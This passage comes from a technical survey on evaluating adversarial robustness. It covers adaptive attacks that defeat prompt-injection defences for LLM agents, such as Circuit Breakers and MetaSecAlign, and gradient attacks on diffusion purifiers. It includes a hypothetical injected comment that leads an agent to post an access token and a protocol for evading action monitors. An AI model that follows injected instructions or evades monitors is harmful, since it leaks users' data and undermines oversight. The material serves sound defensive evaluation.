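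Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks exceeded 90% against most of them. The search reached 96% against MetaSecAlign, up from a reported 2%. Reinforcement learning reached 98% against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers, and bypassed StruQ and Data Sentinel in every case tested.

The table compares the search against a fixed attack text on AgentDojo, a benchmark where an agent uses tools and one tool's output contains an injected instruction.

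| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed text | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed text | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
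| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed text never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so a 0% success rate with a defence in place is not evidence about the defence. GPT-5 Mini was also more resistant to the search. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would break it, but did not test this.

Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on text "still unreliable" and generally recommend the other three kinds of attack. They point out that small changes in wording can shift a model's behaviour unpredictably, and that turning a gradient step back into whole tokens is brittle. Their own experiments hardly test this view, because they used GCG against only one defence, RPO. It succeeded 96% of the time, almost as often as reinforcement learning.

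The study shows that weak attacks misled evaluators, but it doesn't isolate truncation as the cause. Many of the original evaluations used fixed texts, which involve no gradient, or ran a standard attack with little compute. The new attacks differed from the original ones in several ways, including search method, budget and use of details about the defence, and no experiment compared a partial gradient with a fuller one.

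Against Circuit Breakers, success on HarmBench requests rose from 2% with GCG's fixed target to 23% with judged answers and 100% with reinforcement learning. The first increase comes from changing the loss, since Geisler and colleagues kept GCG's other settings. The second has several possible causes. The reinforcement learning attack could write whole passages of fluent text, whereas GCG could change only 20 tokens. The reinforcement learning attack's score still combined the likelihood of a fixed target text with a judge's verdict, so the gain does not come from abandoning fixed targets.

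The search had an advantage over GCG on agents because it ran the complete system for every candidate, so tool replies and later steps affected the score. But it still missed attacks that people found. On the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both the search and the competition covered, the search succeeded in 69%, and at least one person succeeded in every one. Hundreds of people had tried, while the search ran once per combination. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%.

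Nasr and colleagues left out defences in which the agent settles its plan before reading any outside material, because the attack could not succeed against them in most of the chosen tasks. The attacker's text cannot affect which tool calls such an agent makes, so a zero gradient for that choice reflects real robustness. These defences suit only some tasks, since many agents must decide what to do next based on what they read.

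### Purifiers for agents that read web pages

Evaluators can sometimes compute the full gradient of an agent's first decision. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, from November 2026, studies an agent that picks one of five products from a picture of a web shop. The attacker alters the photo of one wrong product by up to 64/255 per pixel value, a visible change, to make the agent choose it. The agent picks the product number that the model scores highest, so the evaluators need no sampling and can differentiate from that score back to the photo. The gradient passes through the vision-language model and every denoising step of the purifier in front of it.

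The test ends at the choice, whereas a real shopping agent would then click on the product, read the next page and perhaps notice the mistake before paying.

The table compares attackers who know the model but not the defence with attackers who optimise through the defence. It gives the share of attacked pages on which the agent still chose correctly.

| Defence | Pages | Defence unknown | Defence known |
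|---|---|---|---|
| Divide-and-Conquer purifier (DC-4) | 60 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| DC-4 with more noise in the background | 60 | 89.2% | 80.8% |
| Purifier with a fixed 20% noise level | 60 | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| Added random noise, no denoising | 60 | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| SSNI purifier | 20 | 45.0% | 30.0% |
| DiffCAP purifier | 20 | 25.0% | 10.0% |

The paper treats the scores in the last column as upper bounds, and its own checks support that caution. The longer attack on 20 pages lowered accuracy by 15 points under the fixed noise level, but only from 97.5% to 95.0% under DC-4. Both purifiers started this check far above their scores in the table, which take the worst of three perturbations per page, so the check may have followed only a weaker perturbation. The 80.8% is the least certain of the high scores because the evaluators did not run the check on that version.

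They also looked for gradient masking, where an attack fails because its gradient is useless. A larger perturbation limit should never make a working attack weaker. On 10 pages, accuracy under DC-4 was 70% at limits of 8/255 and 16/255, 75% at 24/255 and 30% at 128/255. The fall at the largest limit shows that the gradient can steer the attack. With so few pages, the small rise in accuracy could be chance, but the attack did not visibly improve between 8/255 and 24/255. They also did not check 64/255, the limit in the main test.

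### Early and late steps in an image generator

Image generators can also sample their steps, by adding fresh noise as they denoise. In these generators, different steps may control different kinds of harm, so an attack that backpropagates through only a short window of steps can find one kind and miss another.

In *STARE*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to produce images that would lead a vision-language model to continue a sentence in a toxic way. They also trained an editor to rewrite the image prompts. They had no gradient through the vision-language model, so they used a relative of the score-function estimator, with the toxicity of the finished text as the main reward.

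To find out when the harm forms, they zeroed the fine-tuned generator's updates in either the first 15 or the last 20 of 40 denoising steps. The table gives the share of prompts that led to each kind of toxic text.

| Kind of harm | All steps | Early steps zeroed | Late steps zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on identity | 6.1% | 2.3% | 5.9% |
| Threats | 4.4% | 1.8% | 4.2% |
| Insults | 16.0% | 15.6% | 10.3% |
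| Obscenity | 29.7% | 22.2% | 19.8% |
| Any kind | 31.4% | 23.8% | 25.2% |

Zeroing the early steps cut identity attacks by 62% and threats by 58% but hardly affected insults. Zeroing the late steps cut insults by 35% and obscenity by 33% but hardly affected identity attacks or threats. Mao and colleagues explain that early steps set an image's overall content and late steps its details. Obscenity fits this division less well, because zeroing the early steps also cut it by a quarter.

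A prompt attack that differentiates through only the last 20 steps would cover exactly the late steps in this experiment. The truncated gradient would not be zero, because the prompt guides every denoising step, and the attack would probably find insults and obscenity. It could easily miss threats and identity attacks, so an evaluator might conclude that the generator resists them. The evaluator would see little of this in the combined score, because it fell by only 20% to 24% whichever steps Mao and colleagues zeroed.

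This prediction is an inference, since they removed steps from the generator rather than from a gradient. They also showed the pattern on only one generator, and the pattern was sharp only after their attack had fine-tuned that generator. In the unmodified generator, each kind of harm depended more evenly on all the steps, so a short window might miss less there.

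## Scoring an attack on the whole system

A truncated gradient alone can't make a system look more vulnerable than it is, provided that the evaluator runs the finished attack on the complete deployed system and judges the final outcome. Overstatement comes from the scoring, in four common ways:

- The evaluator counts a failure at an intermediate step that later steps would have corrected.
- The evaluator scores the attack on a shortened or substitute pipeline.
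- A lucky random run counts as a success.
- The tested attacker has access or retries that the real one lacks.

### Failures that later steps correct

Suppose an attacker's comment on a code-hosting site tells an agent to create an access token and post it publicly. In 100 runs, the agent opens the token page 60 times. In 45 of those runs it then returns to the user's task or makes a mistake that stops the attack, and in the other 15 it posts the token. An evaluator who scores the first suspicious action reports 60% success, while one who scores the outcome reports 15%. If the developer adds a confirmation step that blocks 12 of the 15 successful attacks, the outcome score falls to 3%. The first-action score stays at 60%, so an evaluator who relies on it would wrongly conclude that the confirmation step does nothing.

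WASP, a benchmark of prompt injections against web agents, scores both stages. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) explains that the intermediate score counts runs in which the attack diverts the agent at any point, while the end-to-end score counts only runs in which the agent completes the attacker's task. WASP's attacks use fixed text, and *ceLLMate* (2025) notes that they seldom succeed end to end.

*MUZZLE* (2026), which generates attacks automatically, measured 20% end-to-end success for WASP's templates and 86.7% for its own attacks, with 10 runs each. But it used goals for which it already had a confirmed end-to-end attack. The 86.7% therefore measures how reliably those attacks repeat, and is probably higher than the success rate across all the goals an attacker might have.

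Scoring one component instead of the whole system can also overstate vulnerability. *Prismata* (2026), a defence for web agents, neutralised 93.1% of attacks on average. Only 0.7% of attacks succeeded, because the agent sometimes ignored injected text that the defence missed. Counting every miss as a success would give a rate of about 7%, ten times the actual one.

An intermediate step is the right place to score an attack if the harm happens there. Once the agent has posted the token, the attacker can use it, even if the agent deletes the post a minute later.

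### Scoring on a shortened pipeline

Scoring an attack on a surrogate process can overstate its success. An evaluator can avoid this by using the surrogate only to compute the gradient, then testing the resulting image on the real defence. When Du and colleagues tested the surrogate attack on DiffPure, the classifier got 80% of images right after a single purification, before any attack. In their tests with the full process, it got about 89%. They attribute the lower figure to the surrogate's denoising steps. An evaluator who scored attacks on the surrogate could mistake those roughly 9 points of ordinary errors for attack success.

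A substitute pipeline can also hide failures. The copied driving planners, for example, missed nearly half of the real planners' collisions. It is hard to predict whether a substitute will show too many failures or too few without running the complete system.

### Scoring rules for randomised systems

If a system draws random numbers on every run, the same perturbed input may fail on one run and not on the next. Let $p$ be the chance that a single run fails. Evaluators use four rules:

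- *One run.* The input counts as broken if a single run fails, which happens with probability $p$.
- *Any failure in N runs*, also called worst-case scoring. The input counts as broken if at least one run fails, with probability $1-(1-p)^N$.
- *Average failure.* The score is the share of the $N$ runs that fail. Its expected value is also $p$, but it varies less than the result of one run.
- *Majority vote.* The input counts as broken if more than half of the runs fail, with probability $\sum_{j>N/2}\binom{N}{j}p^j(1-p)^{N-j}$.

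An input that fails 20% of the time has about an 89% chance ($1-0.8^{10}$) of failing at least once in 10 runs and a 0.6% chance of failing six or more times.

| Chance that one run fails | Any failure in 10 | Majority of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | Almost 0% |
| 5% | 40.1% | Almost 0% |
| 20% | 89.3% | 0.6% |
| 40% | 99.4% | 16.6% |
| 60% | Over 99.9% | 63.3% |
| 80% | Over 99.9% | 96.7% |

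In practice, a voting system returns the most common answer, even if it falls short of a majority. If six of ten runs fail but their wrong answers are split between several classes, the correct answer can still win with four votes.

The average failure rate doesn't show how failures are distributed across images. It is 20% whether every image in a test set fails on 20% of runs or a fifth of the images always fail and the rest never do. With the any-failure rule and 10 runs, the attack breaks 89% of the first set and 20% of the second. With a majority vote, it breaks 0.6% of the first and 20% of the second.

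Kassis and colleagues applied two of the rules to DiffPure with the same corrected gradient, the same 256 images and 10 runs at a time. Robust accuracy was 17.19% with any-failure scoring and 39.45% with a majority vote, a difference of 57 images. Part of the gap is because an attack scored by majority vote usually runs longer before it stops.

The 17.19% applies to a deployed system that purifies each input once and faces an attacker who keeps trying, while the 39.45% applies to one that purifies each input 10 times and votes. Voting need not slow the defender down much, since purifying 10 copies together took 6.5 seconds, compared with 5.3 seconds for one copy. Purifying 128 copies took 26.5 seconds.

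The number of runs in the vote also matters. With 128 runs instead of 10, DiffPure's majority-vote accuracy rose to 47.72%, although the attack also averaged its gradient over 128 samples and so should have been stronger. GDMP's accuracy rose from 16.80% to 32.81%. Many perturbed images probably fail in slightly less than half of all runs, and a vote over more runs classifies those images correctly more often. Any-failure accuracy barely changed, at 17.58% for DiffPure and 5.47% for GDMP.

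The worst-case results also make the attack look more damaging than it is, because Kassis and colleagues compare them with a clean accuracy of 89.06% based on one purification per image. The any-failure rule would lower clean accuracy too, and it did so by about 14 points in tests by Wang and colleagues.

Attacks on language models raise the same issue when evaluators sample several answers and keep the most harmful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that an attack success rate has a clear meaning only once the evaluator has specified what counts as success, the attacker's goals and the conditions of the attack. The paper likens mismatched comparisons to a clinical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another.

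They also sampled answers to 100 harmful prompts at different temperatures (a setting that controls how random the answers are). The average success rate on a single try stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the success rates of individual prompts spread over many more values as the temperature rose. Retrying doesn't help when every prompt either always works or never does, but it helps a lot when many prompts work occasionally, so two settings with the same average can differ greatly in their best-of-many score.

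The judge's mistakes also add up with repeated sampling. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, about 39% of prompts that never produce a harmful answer will have at least one flagged answer after 50 tries.

### Access that the real attacker lacks

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu et al., 2024) measured how much a white-box attacker gains from knowing in advance which noise a version of DiffPure will draw. Robust accuracy was 47.27% against an ordinary white-box attacker. It fell to 45.41% when the attacker knew the noise added at the start, 35.25% when the attacker knew the noise used during denoising, and 16.80% when the attacker knew both.

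For a system that draws fresh noise each time, the 16.80% figure overstates vulnerability by 30 points. An evaluator can make this error by accident if the test code resets the random seed before every run, because the attack then optimises against the same noise the final check uses.

Giving the attacker too much access can still help confirm that a defence holds. *ceLLMate* replaced the attacker with a script that controlled the agent completely, and the defence blocked all 12 attempts. No prompt injection could have given an attacker more control over the agent in those tasks. But if some attempts had succeeded, the test would not have shown that a real injection could make the agent do the same.

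### Resubmission and the first broken run

Kassis and colleagues defend any-failure scoring by arguing that attackers can resubmit. A login system may block someone after about 10 attempts, but a spam or phishing filter often keeps no record of earlier submissions, so the attacker can keep sending the same image until it gets through. A single run per image also gives a poor estimate of how often the system fails on that image.

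Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) made the resubmission argument earlier, in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. The attacker they describe does no further optimisation and needs to see only the system's answer. If one run is correct with probability $q$, then $N$ runs are all correct with probability $q^N$, which falls with each attempt. They tested a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. Even with 100 copies per vote, repeated attempts lowered its accuracy.

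Voting reduces the risk from resubmission but doesn't eliminate it. An image that fools the system in 40% of single runs fools a 10-run vote 16.6% of the time, and an attacker who submits it to that vote 10 times has an 84% chance of succeeding at least once.

Lucas and colleagues recommend fixing the random seed, which removes the benefit of resubmitting the same image because the answer never changes. In their tests, DiffPure kept 67% accuracy with a fixed seed and 88% with fresh noise, and they conclude that most of its robustness does not come from randomness. But their attack was probably weak, since later attacks reduced DiffPure's accuracy to far below 88%. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that fixing the seed reduces robustness much more if the attacker knows the seed.

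Many attacks test the perturbed image at every iteration and record a success the first time a run fails. Du and colleagues argue that this exaggerates success because the first failure may be luck. For one image they examined, the loss was much lower at the first failure than later in the attack, so the perturbation was still weak then.

If an image fails in 0.5% of runs and the attack doesn't change that rate, the chance of at least one failure in 10 runs is 4.9%. The main CIFAR-10 attacks by Kassis and colleagues make up to 1,000 such runs, and over 1,000 runs the chance is 99.3%. Wang and colleagues also score each image by its worst result over all iterations.

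To avoid counting luck, Du and colleagues separate the attack from a validation stage:

1. Run the attack and save one perturbed image for each input, either the last one or the one with the highest loss.
2. Purify the saved image again with fresh noise, once or 50 times.
3. Average the classifier's outputs over those runs and check whether the answer is correct.

For the energy-based purifier, validation takes 27 seconds per image, while repeating the full evaluation takes 13 minutes. Using 50 runs instead of one also makes the score steadier. In three trials on the same 60 images protected by DiffPure, accuracy ranged from 48.33% to 58.33% with one run and from 55.00% to 58.33% with 50.

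Averaging over 50 runs changes the system under test, just as voting does. It makes errors more consistent on images that are misclassified in most runs, and corrects the errors on images that are misclassified in only a few. On DiffPure, averaging lowered accuracy under the exact-gradient attack by 3 points and raised accuracy under DiffAttack by 6. The 50-run score is therefore right for a system that averages its outputs, but not for one that purifies each image once.

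The two positions are compatible. An attacker with 10 submissions gets 10 chances on the deployed system, and lucky runs on the attacker's own computer don't count. The number of fresh runs should match the number of submissions the real attacker can make.

| Deployment | Suitable score |
|---|---|
| One purification per input, one submission allowed | One fresh run of the saved image, or the average failure rate over many |
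| Login that blocks the attacker after 10 attempts | Any failure in 10 fresh runs of the saved image |
| Spam or phishing filter with no limit on submissions | Any failure in as many runs as the attacker can afford |
| System that votes over several runs | Majority vote with the same number of runs, repeated for each submission |

Counting failures during the attack is reasonable for the filter, which allows unlimited attempts, because the attacker can send every intermediate version to the live system. For the login, this method counts hundreds of attempts beyond what the attacker would be allowed.

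Too few runs cause the opposite error. Wang and colleagues prove that an evaluator needs at least $M$ runs to get an unbiased estimate of the risk from $M$ submissions. If the system fails on an image 20% of the time, a single-run test detects the failure only 20% of the time, but an attacker with 10 submissions would succeed 89% of the time.

One set of fresh runs can serve several rules. If $k$ of $N$ runs fail, an unbiased estimate of the chance that the system withstands $M \le N$ submissions is

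$$\binom{N-k}{M}\bigg/\binom{N}{M}$$

If 10 of 50 runs fail, the estimated chance of withstanding 10 submissions is 8.3%. The average failure rate over the same runs is 20%.

### Errors that partly cancel

A study can use a poor gradient, which understates vulnerability, and also count lucky runs, which overstates it. These errors may offset each other and leave the published result close to the right one, as appears to have happened with DiffAttack. The table compares DiffAttack's published robust accuracy with two figures that Du and colleagues obtained by purifying saved images once with fresh noise.

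| Purifier | DiffAttack, published | DiffAttack, fresh run | Exact gradient, fresh run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 46.88% | 55.49% | 45.69% |
| Discrete diffusion purifier | 54.69% | 64.70% | 40.20% |

On DiffPure, rescoring DiffAttack raises accuracy by 9 points and switching to the stronger attack lowers it by 10, so the published figure is about 1 point from the exact-gradient result. On the discrete purifier, rescoring raises accuracy by 10 points and the stronger attack lowers it by 24.5, so the errors cancel much less.

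These differences only roughly measure each error, because the published figures come from different and apparently fewer images, and the exact-gradient attack also dropped DiffAttack's second loss. But a reader who saw only the published and exact-gradient figures for DiffPure might wrongly conclude that DiffAttack's gradients were nearly as good as exact ones.

An attack that stops at a chance failure can also make a system look safer than it is, if the evaluator then retests the image. Suppose the perturbed image makes the system fail in only 10% of runs, but further iterations would have raised this to 70%. Counting the chance failure gives a 100% success rate for that image, while retesting it gives 10%, which understates what the attack could have achieved.

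Liu and colleagues found a fault in the version of AutoAttack meant for randomised systems. It accepts a perturbation after the system misclassifies it once. They changed it to test each candidate 20 times and keep the one the system classifies correctly least often. This change lowered accuracy under attack from 62.11% to 56.25% on DiffPure, and by about 10 points on two related purifiers.

When Kassis and colleagues repeated this test and got 30.86%, they counted an image as broken if any of the 20 runs failed. Liu and colleagues describe the runs as a way to choose between perturbations. Their 56.25% is also close to the 55.96% they got with ordinary PGD, which would be surprising if only one of the two tests allowed 20 chances. The scoring rule may therefore explain part of the 25-point gap between the groups, so the gap is weaker evidence of faulty gradient code than it first appears.

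## Checks to run and facts to report

When a gradient attack fails, the evaluator must find out whether the system resisted it or the attack was faulty. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give a widely used checklist for this, but warn that its items are neither necessary nor sufficient. The items test an attack by its results, and none checks the gradient itself, so long pipelines need additional checks.

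Checking the gradient first makes sense because a useless gradient wastes all the compute spent afterwards. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) recommend the same order in *Indicators of Attack Failure* and run the early tests on a small random sample. Ten or twenty inputs are enough for most checks, as long as the attack failed on some of them.

### 1. Compare the gradient with finite differences

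Fix all the random numbers, move the perturbation slightly in a random direction $v$ and back the other way, and run the complete pipeline both times:

$$D = \frac{L(d+hv) - L(d-hv)}{2h}$$

If the attack's gradient $g_k$ is complete, $D$ equals $g_k \cdot v$ apart from small numerical errors. When the entries of $v$ are independent standard normal numbers, the average of $(a\cdot v)^2$ is $\lVert a\rVert^2$ for any fixed vector $a$. Several directions therefore give an estimate of the lost gradient without a full backward pass:

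$$\text{lost gradient}^2 \approx \frac{\sum_i (D_i - g_k\cdot v_i)^2}{\sum_i D_i^2}$$

Using 20 directions takes 40 forward runs, about as much compute as 13 exact gradients with checkpointing. The estimate is then typically within about 25% of the true value.

The evaluator should also test whether the loss rises in the direction of the attack's next update, $\mathrm{sign}(g_k)$. If the loss falls, the attack is making the system perform better.

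Making $h$ ten times smaller should leave $D$ about the same. If $D$ keeps changing as $h$ shrinks further, the pipeline may be chaotic or contain a rounding step, and finite differences are then a poor test. A text prompt can't be changed by an arbitrarily small amount, so an evaluator can instead swap single tokens and count how often the gradient correctly predicts whether the loss rises.

Agreement shows only that the gradient of the evaluator's chosen loss is correct at the perturbations tested. The attack may still use the wrong loss or get stuck.

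### 2. Compute the full gradient on a shortened pipeline

With ten steps instead of 100, ordinary automatic differentiation usually fits in memory and takes seconds. The evaluator first sets the attack code to cover all ten steps and compares its gradient with the one from automatic differentiation. A difference much above $10^{-6}$ suggests a coding error, though this check can miss an error if both versions omit the same path. The evaluator then restores the attack's usual window and computes the cosine between the truncated and full gradients to see how much the window changes the direction. A cosine near or below zero is a bad result.

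Good agreement on ten steps does not guarantee good agreement on 100, because effects that build up slowly may not have appeared by step ten. Repeating the comparison at two or three lengths is safer.

A shortened pipeline can also produce useful attacks. Croce and colleagues used BPDA to attack the defence that can change each pixel by up to 8/255. They optimised the perturbations against 5 of the defence's 20 steps and scored them on all 20. On three classifiers, this attack did 5 to 8 points better than one that ignored the defence.

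### 3. Sweep the window up to the full length

The evaluator starts with a truncation window of one step and doubles it until it covers the whole pipeline. Merin's procedure gives the gradient for every window from one full backward pass per input. The evaluator then runs a short attack with each of several windows to see which reaches the highest final loss. If the gradient's direction is still changing or the loss is still rising at the longest window tried, the sweep stopped too early.

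Longer windows do not always produce stronger attacks. *DRIFT* (2026) attacks a robot's control model that generates each movement in ten denoising steps. It adds a patch to what the model sees to maximise the change in the model's output, either at the first step only or summed over more steps. The first step's gradient partly opposes those of the late steps, with a cosine of about −0.35 for the last one. With all ten steps included, the summed gradient is only 45% as long as it would be if all the gradients pointed the same way, and the attack succeeds less often than with the first step alone. Because *DRIFT* adds a separate loss for each step, this result depends on the choice of loss as well as the window. The result is a good reason to record the attack's success on the real task in every sweep.

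The step size can also distort a sweep. *You Only Look One Step* (2025) describes an attack that adjusts the starting noise of a 30-step image generator so that a classifier mislabels the result. With full backpropagation, the attack succeeded only about 50% of the time, which the paper attributes to information failing to reach the starting noise. But the attack used gradient descent with a fixed learning rate for 30 updates, so a gradient that was small but still informative could have caused the same failure. An evaluator should tune the step size separately for each window or use only the gradient's signs.

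### 4. Search without gradients at equal compute

Carlini and colleagues treat a gradient-free search beating a gradient attack as strong evidence that the gradient is faulty. They recommend comparing the two input by input, because averages can hide cases where only the search succeeds. The same check applies directly to truncated gradients.

If a gradient-free search does worse than a gradient attack at equal compute, this does little to confirm the gradient for a long pipeline, and less than it would for an ordinary classifier. An attack with 100 iterations and 20 EOT samples uses as much compute as about 6,000 forward runs, so a search that averages 20 runs per candidate can try only 300 perturbations. Carlini and colleagues note that such searches sometimes need over 100,000 queries and that randomised systems often defeat them. It is therefore worth giving the search far more compute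 on a few inputs.

The suggestion to try at least 10,000 random perturbations per input also needs changing. On a 100-step purifier, that would take over three times as much compute as a 100-iteration attack with 10 EOT samples. A few dozen perturbations are enough to show whether the attack does better than random noise.

The search itself needs a control, which is a run without the defence. Croce and colleagues re-examined a defence that shifts each image to make the classifier more confident in its initial answer. In the original evaluation, a search that used only the predicted labels left accuracy at 86.0% both with and without the defence. Accuracy on clean images was 88.0%, so the search was hardly working. A better search with 10,000 queries lowered accuracy to 66.6% in both cases.

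### 5. Transfer attacks from the undefended model

This transfer check takes one ordinary attack on the undefended model and one forward run of the complete pipeline for each input. If the transferred perturbations succeed on inputs where the attack on the complete pipeline fails, the attack on the pipeline needs repair. For example, the defence that raises the classifier's confidence had a reported robust accuracy of 79.2%, but perturbations made for the undefended classifier lowered it to 63.7%.

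A failed transfer attack proves little, since many defences remove perturbations made for the plain classifier. Croce and colleagues tested a purifier that uses a second network to detect and reduce signs of an attack. The plain classifier had 49.3% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Adding the purifier appeared to help, because accuracy was 56.0% under transferred perturbations, but it fell to 43.8% under an attack on the whole defence. On SVHN, a set of house-number photos, accuracy under the two attacks differed by 33 points.

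### 6. Raise the perturbation limit

Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy as the limit on pixel changes increases to half the range of pixel values. At that limit, an attacker can turn any image solid grey, so accuracy must fall to random guessing, which is 10% with ten equally common classes. Accuracy that rises with the limit, or levels off well above chance, indicates a fault in the attack. The plot should also include a limit of zero, where accuracy must match the figure without an attack.

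An attack with a zero gradient usually fails this test, but one with a poor gradient can pass because large changes break a system even when they are poorly chosen. Passing therefore does not show that the attack works well at the limit of interest.

In other pipelines, the evaluator needs to increase different quantities for this check. For a fine-tuning safeguard, these can be the number of training steps and harmful examples. For an agent, the evaluator can let the attacker control more text and more tool replies. An agent that settles its plan before reading outside material may genuinely resist even an attacker with this added control.

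### 7. Add iterations, restarts and EOT samples

The evaluator doubles each setting in turn until the score stops changing. Pintor and colleagues consider an attack unfinished if its last 10 iterations contributed at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss. They also found that the PGD implementations in four popular Python libraries returned the last perturbation even when an earlier one had succeeded. An evaluator should therefore also save the best perturbation and retest it with fresh noise.

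Carlini and colleagues argue that few realistic attackers could run 100 iterations but not 1,000. This argument is harder to apply to long pipelines, where one 100-iteration experiment can take days, but an evaluator can still run the longer attack on a few inputs that survived the shorter one. *ADBM* criticises an earlier attack on DiffPure for using too few iterations or EOT samples, even though it had the full gradient. *TARO* (2026), which presents a newer purification defence, tests one attack on only 64 images, too few for a precise score, because running 20 EOT samples one after another for 100 iterations took so long.

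The step size also affects the measured accuracy. When Du and colleagues attacked their smooth energy-based purifier with identity BPDA, an adaptive step size left 56.67% accuracy in a single run and a fixed one left 44.14%.

Two other warning signs are easy to spot in published results. One is a single-step attack beating an attack with many small steps, which should be stronger. This happened often in the original tests of the self-supervised purifier. The other is an attack built for randomised systems doing worse on them than the standard version, which it should beat. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* notes cases where this happened with AutoAttack.

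A score can stop changing even when the gradient is wrong. Du and colleagues ran identity BPDA and the full gradient on the same smooth purifier, each for 100 iterations with 20 EOT samples. Accuracy averaged over 50 validation runs was 49.80% with identity BPDA and 6.08% with the full gradient.

### The checks on a reversed gradient

The pipeline with two opposing effects shows which checks detect a reversal. The attack on it uses a 4-step window and moves from $d = 0$ to $d = 1$, where the loss is −0.96. For the transfer attack, the fast-fading part of the state represents the undefended model and the slow part represents the defence.

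| Check | Result | Reversal found? |
|---|---|---|
| Finite differences | −0.96 measured, +0.84 from the attack's code | Yes |
| Full gradient on an 8-step copy | +0.28 | No |
| Full gradient on a 20-step copy | −0.64 | Yes |
| Sweep that stops at 4 steps | 0.70, 0.93, 0.84 | No |
| Sweep to all 40 steps | 0.28 at 8, −0.44 at 16, −0.96 at 40 | Yes |
| Trying both ends of the range | Loss of +0.96 at $d = -1$ | Yes |
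| Transfer attack | Also chooses $d = 1$ | No |
| Limit raised from 1 to 10 | Loss falls to −9.6 | Yes |
| Ten times more iterations | Loss stays at −0.96 | No |

The test that works with the least compute is two forward runs, one at each end of $d$'s range. This is possible only because $d$ is a single number. For an image, the closest equivalent is finite differences.

Random restarts can hide the fault. If the attack restarts from ten random points and keeps the best perturbation, it reaches an average loss of about 0.78. That result comes entirely from the random starting points, since every update makes the loss worse. With thousands of coordinates, random starting points would rarely do that well.

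Pintor and colleagues propose six automatic tests, but only the one that runs an attack without a size limit would reliably flag this case. The others detect faults such as a missing gradient, an unstable loss or an unfinished attack, but here the gradient is non-zero, the loss is smooth and the attack settles quickly.

### Guidance on adaptive attacks

An evaluator who runs these checks still has to work out how to design the attack. Tramèr and colleagues argue that no one can automate this, and that the best attacks are usually simple. Two of their recommendations can conflict in a long pipeline. One is to attack the whole defence end to end if it is differentiable, which rules out truncation. The other is to find the few components that matter and target those, which can justify a partial gradient like the one that worked in the driving tests.

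They also recommend a consistent loss, where a higher value always corresponds to a stronger attack. A loss measured at an intermediate step is often inconsistent.

Recent guidance mostly concerns language models. *Position* (2025) argues that security problems in language models are less clearly defined and harder to evaluate than small changes to images. Nasr and colleagues advise researchers to try to break their own defences by hand and to make them easy for others to attack. They warn that automatic judges can be fooled, and they checked their own successful attacks manually. They say an evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

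*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a protocol for testing defences that check an agent's actions from outside the model. The attacker knows the policy the defence enforces and optimises text against the real monitor. The attacker also tries to forge the labels that mark where data came from, to talk users into approving harmful actions, and to probe the policy for leaks. Besides attack success, the protocol measures how much useful work the agent still does and how often it asks for approval.

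The protocol also specifies in advance what each result would mean. Evaluators of other pipelines could do the same, for example by deciding before the test how large a gap between two windows would count as a fault.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) presents AttackBench, which compares attack implementations under a common protocol and ranks them on a public leaderboard. The ranking helps testers choose reliable code, but highly ranked code may still compute a gradient that leaves out some steps of a new pipeline.

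### A reporting form

Readers can't judge a robust-accuracy figure without knowing how the gradient was cut or approximated. They could answer most questions from published code, but reading it takes time, and without it they have much more work to do. According to Carlini and colleagues, the researchers who re-evaluated the ICLR 2018 defences spent five times longer rebuilding them than testing them. A form with seven entries gives readers the main facts at once.

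Shor, Fetaya and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers*, are a useful example because they deliberately used short windows. Their systems first fit a small network that reproduces an image, adjusting 512 numbers over 10 steps of gradient descent, and then classify those numbers. For 3D shapes, the fitting takes 500 steps. The table shows the form filled in for their truncated attack, which runs every fitting step but cuts the backward pass into segments.

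| Entry | Clothing images (Fashion-MNIST) | 3D shapes (ModelNet10) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the perturbation enters | Every fitting step | Every fitting step |
| Paths the gradient follows | Through the fitting, within each segment | Through the fitting, within each segment |
| Window and total length | 5 of 10 steps | 5 of 500 steps |
| Approximations | None within a segment | A continuous stand-in for flipping cells of the shape on or off |
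| Compute | 100 iterations, about 10 seconds per image | 100 iterations |
| Scoring rule | Accuracy after the complete fitting | Accuracy after the complete fitting |
| Claim the result supports | Robust accuracy is at most 34.1% at a limit of 32/256 | The system resists this attack to the measured extent |

Readers can check the image result against other attacks that Shor and colleagues ran at the same limit. Accuracy was 48% under the full gradient through all 10 steps, 15.9% under identity BPDA and 5% under AutoAttack. The best supported claim is therefore that robust accuracy is at most 5%, and the 34.1% mainly reflects the weakness of the truncated attack. Shor and colleagues attribute much of the apparent robustness to obfuscated gradients.

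They attribute the full gradient's poor result to the gradient vanishing as it passes back through the fitting. But their attacks used the Adam optimiser, which cancels most of a uniform shrinkage, so this explanation is probably incomplete. Comparing the gradient with finite differences would show whether it was wrong or merely hard to follow. AutoAttack's success does not show which, because AutoAttack combines gradient attacks with a gradient-free search and took about 427 seconds per image.

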